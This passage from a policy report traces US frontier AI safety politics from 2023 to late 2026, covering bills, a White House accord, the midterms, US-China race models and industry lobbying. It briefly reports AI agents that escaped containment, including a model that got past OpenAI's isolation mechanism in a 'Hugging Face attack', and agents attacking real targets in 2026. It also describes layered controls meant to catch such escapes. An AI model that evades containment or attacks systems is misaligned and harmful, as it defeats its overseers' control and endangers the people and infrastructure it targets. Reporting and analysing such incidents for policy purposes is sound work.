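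A deal was difficult partly because of the concessions it would require. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not in the talks. She opposed a light-touch law and would not accept one that overrode state rules unless the federal standard was strong. Many Republicans wanted industry to take the lead, and Trump could veto anything stricter. The matter was also less urgent for Republican senators than the headlines suggested. Several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay.

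Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the stage at which Cantwell's bills had died in 2024. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will expire unless it passes before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were already debating how to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

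### From a select committee to a ban

Members of Congress proposed many other measures in 2026. Basu and Roll Call describe a far wider range of proposals than the Senate considered in 2023.

| Sponsors | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison |
| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
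| Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control |
| Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Require published safety frameworks and block state laws on AI development for three years |
| Ruben Gallego | Create a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI with subpoena power |

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to make it a crime to build superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Their proposal was stricter than anything in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023, which would have licensed powerful models rather than banned them. It also went beyond what the companies wanted. Amodei asked for a slower pace, and several of the companies were openly pursuing superintelligence.

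Hawley and Blumenthal had also scaled back their proposals. Their new bill had no licensing requirement, and Hawley presented it as a way to put "a little more process" around tests that the administration was already doing informally. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Hawley also planned to investigate the Hugging Face attack and sent Altman 16 questions about it.

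Lieu had moved the other way. In December 2024 he signed a House report that recommended small steps through existing agencies, but by September 2026 he wanted officials to be able to switch off a model. His co-sponsor was a Texas Republican, which shows that some members of the president's party did not share the president's view. In Michigan, Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

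None of these bills had enough support for a floor vote. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was nearly gone.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day that Cruz and Klobuchar admitted their talks had stalled, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had begun calling AI "super intelligence", and that day he ordered federal agencies to use the term. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign.

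Mascellino sets out four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
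3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If an agent escapes from a test, for example, the controls should detect it and the internal team should find out why the barrier failed. The auditor can then judge whether the repair is adequate, and if it isn't, the board committee can insist on a better one. This could help in a company like OpenAI, whose executives reportedly ignored internal warnings, because the auditor can reach the board without going through the executives.

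But the companies already had many of these safeguards. OpenAI had a mechanism to isolate its models from the web, and the model behind the Hugging Face attack got past it (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The signatories also set no level of risk at which a company must stop. An auditor can therefore find that a company's controls work as designed even if the design allows too much danger.

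The accord has no penalties. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The accord's text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Biden's officials had also called their commitments a first step towards binding rules, which never came.

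The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". Trump had set it up in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
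| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board check that the company is keeping its promises |

These dates at least let outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor, which is more than they could check for most of the 2023 promises. But the companies did not agree on a date for finishing the audits. The standards due in January are internal, and the companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors will report to each company's own board. Illinois law, by contrast, will require large developers to have a yearly audit from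 2028 and to publish it.

### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. A few months earlier, only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll had named AI as one of their top two issues.

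The two figures come from different questions, so they do not show that AI's weight with voters rose ninefold. A voter can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only two as the most important. The exit poll figure also combines AI with data centres, so the majority would include someone who voted against a local data centre and never thought about loss of control. AI probably became more important to voters after the summer's attacks, but measuring the change would require asking the same question before and after them.

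It is even less clear that AI decided the result. The AI policy publication Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have swung votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters had many other complaints.

Politicians nevertheless treated AI as an issue that could win support. It became part of the contest for Senate majority leader when Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer. In a letter to both men, the Colorado Democrat Hickenlooper (2026) named AI safety as one of three priorities for the party, alongside affordability and accountability. He suggested a select committee and asked the next leader to consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves without people in charge.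 Van Hollen answered with a plan for compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint committee of both houses (Giella, 2026). In 2023 Schumer had kept such discussions in closed forums, which Hickok and Rotenberg consider a serious mistake.

Hickenlooper's letter also shows how broad the subject had become. He mentioned entry-level jobs, energy bills and farmers' water before the risk of a catastrophe. Democrats, who will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027, plan a similarly mixed set of investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists plans that range from AI companies and surveillance to possible corruption in dealings between Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

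The new majority will still need Republican votes to pass a law. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would then need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill, and at least 11 to reach the 67 needed to override a veto if every senator votes. Before the election, Basu predicted that agreement on federal regulation was unlikely until early 2029, whichever party won.

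### Late 2023 and late 2026 compared

| | Late 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Concern in the White House and both parties; one of Schumer's nine forums on catastrophe | More concern in Congress and the companies; a president who dismisses most of the warnings |
| Institutions | A US AISI that the government had only just announced | A testing centre without a permanent head; classified tests by security agencies; a White House task force |
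| Obligations | A federal reporting duty about to begin; voluntary commitments; no state frontier law | No federal reporting duty; a voluntary accord; a law in force in California, with New York and Illinois to follow in January 2027 |

Political attention to frontier AI safety recovered in 2026, and outside the White House it passed its 2023 level. The most alarming testimony in 2023 concerned what future models might do, whereas by late 2026 politicians were reacting to attacks that had already happened and could cite polls showing that most Americans wanted slower development. Even the administration's documents changed. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan did not list loss of control among the dangers to test for, but the accord he signed in September 2026 covers models that enter computer systems on their own.

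Institutions only partly recovered. The government can test models in ways it could not in 2023, and Trump's task force has the attention of senior officials. But the most important tests are secret, and the public centre that was supposed to lead the work has published nothing since the summer. A select committee would give Congress some expertise of its own, if the Senate creates one.

Standing federal rules still require less of developers than Biden's order did, although officials held back some models case by case in 2026. The states do much more than in 2023, when none had a frontier safety law. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two more Californian bills. SB 813, LaCasse reports, requires a state agency to designate by January 2028 independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors a year later. Neither bill includes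 the shutdown requirement that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

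## How much of the retreat was due to rivalry with China?

American politicians and companies often cited rivalry with China when they opposed new safety rules. The rivalry explains much of their language and some of their resistance to anything that might delay a model. It does not explain as well when the retreat began, or why the Trump administration abolished a reporting requirement that delayed nothing while also allowing China to buy better chips.

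### The race argument

If advanced AI will give great military and economic power to the country that leads in it, and China will build it whatever the United States does, then American developers who slow down to be careful would give up their country's lead without making it safer. The dangerous technology would still arrive, but under China's control.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this case in a widely read series of essays in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute used it against a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. It argued that a ban by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as quoted by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

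Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the argument into a simple game. They work at RAND, an American research organisation. In their game, two countries each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and neither knows what the other has chosen. One of them will certainly develop AGI first. The outcome depends on four quantities:

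- *A*, the value of coming first
- *B*, the value of coming second, since the slower country can still adopt the technology
- *x*, the chance that a careful country beats one that races, which is less than a half
- *c*, the expected harm to both countries if either of them races

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20%. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances, so if both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If the United States is careful, China races and *c* is 1, the United States can expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 2.6. The table gives the American payoff first in each pair.

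| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 1 | Payoffs if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| US races, China careful | 7.4, 2.6 | 5.4, 0.6 |
| US careful, China races | 2.6, 7.4 | 0.6, 5.4 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When *c* is 1, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. Both countries therefore race and get 5 each, although both would have got 6 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 3, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too (6 against 5.4). Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither country gains by breaking it alone. In general, racing against a careful rival pays only if

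(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

which here means that *c* must be below 2.4.

But even when *c* is 3, a country that expects its rival to race should race too, because 3 is better than 0.6. This is the strongest form of the race argument. Someone who accepts that AI is very dangerous can still favour racing if they are sure that China will not hold back.

### When restraint makes sense

The RAND game assumes that one country racing is enough to create the full danger, so a country that is careful while its rival races suffers the full harm and also loses its lead. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

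Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a country that pauses and still wins has prevented a catastrophe. They assume that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of losing control. If two equally capable countries compete for a winner-take-all prize, and both have a good idea of what it takes to win, the model's formulas give two thresholds. Pausing alongside a rival that also pauses is the better choice once a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Pausing alone is better only once it would be about 8.9 times as bad, because pausing alone cuts a country's chance of winning from 50% to 18%.

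*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the same choice in terms of probability. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Several heads of AI companies have put the chance at 10% or more, so a pact could hold on those estimates.

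Nobody can measure these quantities, so the models cannot establish which game the United States and China are playing. Whether a government seeks a pact or races depends largely on what its officials believe. An official who accepted Sunak's case in 2023 would put *c* high and look for a pact, while one who thinks loss of control is science fiction would put it low and race. The race argument therefore cannot fully explain why governments stopped worrying about catastrophe, because its conclusion depends partly on how worried they already were.

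A country's decision to race also depends on when it expects AGI to arrive. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which a country can punish a racer by racing from then on. This threat works best when AGI is probably far off and careful development brings more benefit than racing in the meantime. If the next round might decide the race, a racer could win before anyone punished it. Altman's confidence in 2025 that AGI would arrive during Trump's term therefore made racing look wiser.

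In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely, because the country that is behind has a reason to strike first. They argue that a race also makes loss of control more likely and threatens liberal democracy. They conclude that the United States and China face a problem of trust, which cooperation could solve. Cooperation would work only if each country could check on the other, and nobody has yet shown that a government could reliably detect a secret training run.

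### How the argument spread

Some opponents of regulation cited rivalry with China from the start. In April 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, rejected the proposed six-month pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. But fear of China did not yet rule out cooperation or strict regulation. Altman told a conference in Beijing that June that American and Chinese researchers should work together on AI safety, and in September Blumenthal and Hawley included both export controls and licences in their framework.

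By July 2024 Altman's emphasis had changed, and he wrote in the *Washington Post* of a choice between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian governments. On 19 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The bipartisan commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, wanted the government to give leading AI and data-centre companies long contracts and priority for supplies. The commission offered little evidence that China had a comparable programme.

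DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 reasons through a problem in writing before it answers, and it did about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, a figure that left out earlier research and the cost of the chips. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and others compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's achievement. *Racing Dynamics*, an unsigned online research summary, points out that DeepSeek matched Western models without surpassing them and still depended on American hardware.

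DeepSeek's R1 model helped companies argue for fewer rules. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and asked for relief from state AI laws. Less than two years earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked senators for a licensing agency. Anthropic responded to the same model by asking the government for tighter chip controls and more testing of models for national security risks, so rivalry with China did not necessarily lead a company to oppose safety measures.

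### What DeepSeek cannot explain

Much of the retreat, including the Senate roadmap, the renaming of France's summit and the veto of SB 1047, came before DeepSeek released R1. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day of the release, but the Republican Party had already promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal it.

The success of DeepSeek's R1 model probably made Vance's message in Paris three weeks later more persuasive, and it was a ready example at Cruz's hearing in May of what America might lose. A senator who wanted pre-release tests then had to explain why such tests would not help China.

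A more general fear of China is harder to rule out as a cause, because it began before the retreat. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. But a year later it required safety reports from developers. The fear was present both when regulation increased in 2023 and when it decreased in 2025, so something else must have changed as well.

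### Selling chips to the rival

Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and China cannot yet make enough of them. A government that fears a Chinese victory can therefore slow China down by withholding chips. Doing so gives the leading country more time to be careful and, in the RAND game, would raise *x*, the chance that a careful United States still comes first.

In 2025 the Trump administration mostly loosened these controls. In May it scrapped a Biden rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. In April it had stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision in July and then arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

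Officials defended selling chips to China as a way to win the AI race. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. On this view, China would remain dependent on Nvidia, and Chinese chipmakers would lose customers. The plan could make sense in a contest over market share, but it makes much less sense if the winner gains a decisive military advantage, because every chip sold helps China train a stronger model.

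China bought few of the chips. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said there had been a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese built up their own industry, which he thought was many years behind (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The sales may have done little harm, but mainly because Chinese buyers ordered so few chips.

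By then policy was becoming stricter again. A Chinese company can rent American chips in a third country's data centre over the internet, without importing any. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to align controls on this remote access with those on shipments. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licences for five more countries.

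The new rule fits a security motive well, but it came almost 22 months after Trump revoked Biden's safety order. An administration mainly afraid of a Chinese victory would probably have closed this gap first. The Trump administration's choices in 2025 suggest it cared at least as much about sales and freeing American companies from rules as about beating China.

### Is China racing?

The race argument also depends on China continuing to develop AI regardless of what the United States does. There is good evidence that Chinese companies want to build the most advanced AI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, so the United States could lose its lead if it paused for long.

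The Chinese government's intentions are less clear. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the strongest models. The government also requires companies to pass tests before offering a model to the public, and China's leaders have warned about losing control of AI. In July 2025, three days after Trump published his plan to win the AI race, China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Such proposals are easy to make, and they appeal to countries that resent American power. Still, they are a reason not to assume that China would refuse every agreement.

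China's pace may also depend on America's. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. To the extent that Chinese developers copy what American companies release, slower American progress would slow them too, so American restraint would reduce the danger somewhat even without a treaty. It would have less effect on Chinese companies that make their own discoveries, and more of them will probably do so as they improve.

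### Would safety rules lose the race?

Many supporters of regulation accept that the United States is in a race with China and argue that this makes testing and security more important. A country gains little from building a model first if a rival can steal the weights or if its own armed forces cannot rely on the model. Wang and colleagues found that companies had disclosed very little about how they protect their weights, so a government worried about China had a strong reason to ask them for details.

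Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, warn that putting unreliable AI into weapons and infrastructure would give adversaries new faults to exploit. They point out that American engineers developed formal risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. One of them, Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should never expose people to more than the ordinary risks of living, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. The precedent shows that a country can set safety limits during an arms race. But Starr's limit applied to power stations and did not slow warhead production, whereas a rule on frontier models would affect the technology that the United States and China are competing over.

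*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) avoids the argument over speed and recommends that the United States concentrate on preventing disasters and making its systems resilient, however the race goes.

Opponents reply that safety measures take time and money, and that a small lead leaves little of either to spare. The White House cut the testing period in its 2026 order to 30 days after worries of this kind. A company can keep training its next model while officials test the current one, so most of the cost comes from delayed sales. The cost grows if officials find a problem or take longer than they promised. Even if a 30-day test stopped all of a company's work, it would use about an eighth of an eight-month lead. A month matters more for hacking, where AISI found that the best open models were only four to seven months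 behind.

The argument from the race with China is stronger against some rules than others. It is strongest against a pause by the United States alone. Its strength against licensing depends on how quickly the agency works. It hardly applies to a duty to report training runs and test results, because a company can file a report without stopping work, yet this was the duty Trump abolished. Cruz's objections to official testing and guidance in 2025 also went well beyond what competing with China required.

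### The talks of 2026

American officials spoke of winning, but they also began to negotiate. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, after the summer's attacks by AI agents, economic officials from the two countries met in New York. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, though officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

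Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments stated in writing that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". As quoted, neither statement defines an incident or specifies what a government must report. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though some experts valued the working groups because they could stop problems from escalating.

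A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power grid, officials in Washington could quickly tell Beijing that the US government had not ordered the attack. But neither country would learn from the channel how fast or how carefully the other was developing AI. Both would need that information for a stable agreement to hold back.

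Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention such an agreement. It reports only that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Both governments had recorded the narrower promise Biden and Xi made in November 2024 that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

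Nothing the two governments put in writing in 2026 limits what a company may build. In the same interview, Bessent said that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

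## What else explains the retreat?

Rivalry with China explains only part of the retreat. Writers on AI policy have suggested other causes, including changes of government, industry money, mistakes by safety advocates and the tendency of most issues to fade from view. Politicians may also have relaxed because no catastrophe followed the warnings of 2023. All of these may have contributed, but some explain a given event better than others.

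### New governments in Washington and London

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser to the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, lists changes of government first among possible causes, followed by competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition. If changes of government explain the retreat, policy should have changed soon after a new party took office and stayed much the same where the old one remained.

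Part of the retreat fits a partisan explanation well. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, and the bipartisan bills on standards and the US AISI stalled after the Republican victory. A Democratic president would probably have kept the order's reporting duty.

Changes of government do not fully explain the retreat. The Senate roadmap left out licensing while Democrats held both the Senate and the White House. Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 five weeks before the 2024 election. France signed the Bletchley declaration and later dropped "safety" from the summit's name under the same president.

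In Britain, Labour promised more regulation than Sunak had, then failed to introduce it. Sunak had taken a personal interest in AI safety, so his departure may still explain why Downing Street talked about it less, but AISI kept growing after he left.

Party politics also made the retreat easier. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, an essay from the week after the Paris summit, Anton Leicht argues that Republicans had come to see safety as Biden-era regulation, while Democrats had never adopted it as their own cause. He notes that Democrats said little when Vance dismissed safety in Paris. Trump could therefore repeal Biden's policy with little opposition.

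### Lobbyists and investors

Mike Tanglis and Eileen O'Grady (2026) blame industry in *Generative Influence*, a report for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants AI regulated. They searched federal disclosures for lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. They found 1,332 in 2022, 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, by which time more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on these subjects. They conclude that the surge "effectively throttled" federal regulation.

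The timing fits their argument. Nearly four-fifths of the increase had come by the end of 2024, the year Congress settled for research money and voluntary standards. In 2025, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring.

The number of AI lobbyists is a rough measure of pressure against frontier rules. It would include someone who mentioned AI once in a year of work on hospital payments, as well as a lobbyist for a safety group. Most of the clients came from outside the technology industry. Lobbying also increases when laws are likely, so the rise in 2023 may show only that companies had noticed the Senate's interest.

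*The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press report that ABC News carried before the 2024 election, describes lobbyists who spent much of their time explaining the technology with slides and briefing papers. Their main aim was to persuade Congress that fears of AI were overblown and that it should not copy the European Union. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said, "The constant theme is don't do what the EU has done." Max Tegmark, whose institute published the pause letter, compared academics' efforts to explaining something in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

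Both lawmakers and lobbyists told the reporters that the campaign had worked, and pointed to the lack of legislation. Lobbyists have an interest in saying so. One of them, Craig Albright of the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also said that on AI they were "pushing on an open door". If Congress was already receptive, lobbying may have given members reasons for a decision they were inclined to make.

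Company spending figures do little to show how far lobbying explains the retreat. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Sludge (2026), but that total covers every issue from taxes to copyright. The leading AI developers increased their spending most noticeably in 2026. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that in the first half of that year OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports a further jump in the third quarter, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of new rules. Because spending rose along with the threat of regulation, it is hard to tell how far the money reduced that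 threat.

Companies can also influence a government without lobbying it. A leader who wants AI companies to invest at home, as Macron did at the Paris summit, has a reason to avoid rules that might send them elsewhere. The boom in data centres also gave more industries a stake in AI policy. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 68 lobbyists who named data centres in 2022 and more than 400 in 2025, and a trade group founded in November 2025 includes ExxonMobil and the power company Duke Energy. Investment may be why several governments began to stress growth at about the same time. But companies were still investing heavily in 2026, when safety returned to the political agenda.

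### The campaign money of 2025 and 2026

AI companies and investors began spending heavily on elections only after most of the retreat had happened. They used super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, a month after Trump published his plan to win the AI race. Its rival, Public First, followed a few months later.

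Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and political nonprofits before the midterms. That total includes money from both camps. The table draws on Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), NOTUS (2026) and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

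| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, with an initial $20 million to a linked nonprofit |
| Money raised | $125 million in the second half of 2025, with affiliated groups | $80 million by June 2026, according to the nonprofit |
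| Alex Bores's primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave its money on the condition that nobody use it on elections. He calculates that the Bores race alone took about two-fifths of what the two networks spent in primaries. Bores, a New York legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by beating Bores.

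The network then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Crypto money can make the AI industry's defeat look larger than it was. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto or AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But about $170 million of that $250 million came from the crypto industry, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost,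 so a bad year for their party explains some of the result.

A super PAC can be useful to its donors even when its candidates lose, if other politicians drop a bill for fear of becoming the next target. How often this happened cannot be known from election results. Even so, senators of both parties were negotiating a safety bill in September 2026, three months after Leading the Future had spent millions against Bores. The industry was also divided. By late June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

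### A catastrophe that did not arrive

AI laboratories kept training more powerful models after the 2023 pause letter, hundreds of millions of people used them, and nothing happened on the scale of the disasters experts had described to Congress. A politician could reasonably have felt the experts had exaggerated.

Leicht comes closest to making this argument. He writes that many dangers prompt a political response because they first do visible harm at a small scale. Support for nuclear power in the United States, for example, fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI might give no such warning, since it "could go well up until it goes really badly". If so, each year without visible harm would weaken the case for precautions even as the danger grew.

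How much a quiet year should change somebody's mind depends on what they thought the warning meant. Imagine a minister who in 2023 gave even odds that the warnings were right. Suppose the minister understood them to be about later systems, so that even if they were right, the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2024 was only 2%. After two quiet years, the probability that the warnings were right would be

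(0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5) ≈ 49%

which is hardly a change. If the minister had instead taken them to mean a 50% chance of catastrophe by then, the same two years would bring the figure down to

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 33%.

Most of the warnings of 2023 did not say when a catastrophe might happen. Altman wanted licences for models that did not yet exist, and the statement on extinction gave no date. Dario Amodei mentioned a timeframe of two or three years in his Senate testimony, but that period was far from over when Schumer's group published its roadmap. No predicted catastrophe was therefore overdue when Congress changed course, though people who remembered only the alarm may have thought otherwise.

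There is little direct evidence that politicians reasoned this way. The closest is in two 2024 reports, from the Commerce Department and the House task force, which found too little evidence of danger so far to restrict open models. Americans' fear of extinction also dipped between late 2024 and early 2025, which fits this explanation. But the largest EU countries were already resisting binding rules eight months after GPT-4 came out, which was too soon for the absence of disaster to have reassured anyone much.

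The events of 2026 support the explanation better. AI agents attacked real targets that July, and within weeks politicians who had ignored frontier safety were proposing laws. The attacks revived the issue even though none was close to a catastrophe. Leicht had worried that the first serious accident might come too late to learn from.

### The advocates' own choices

Leicht thinks safety advocates are also partly responsible for the retreat, because they relied for too long on a method that had worked in 2023. Ministers knew then that they did not understand AI. Safety researchers were among the few people who could explain it to them, and they included warnings in their explanations. He credits this approach with Sunak's summit and institute.

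By 2025 officials knew more about AI, and often thought they knew more than they did, so they felt less need for outside experts. The experts had also taken sides. An aide could find a researcher's position on SB 1047 with one search, which made it hard for that researcher to pass as neutral.

Advocates then needed ordinary political strength but had little. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but did not consider them a priority, and neither party adopted the issue as its own. A cause without voters or a party can still succeed if its policies carry so little political risk that both parties will pass them quietly, but Leicht thought safety rules looked politically risky because opponents could blame them for slower growth or a Chinese lead. He traces the lack of public support to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Much of the AI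 safety community came from this movement, which had chosen to persuade influential people rather than the general public.

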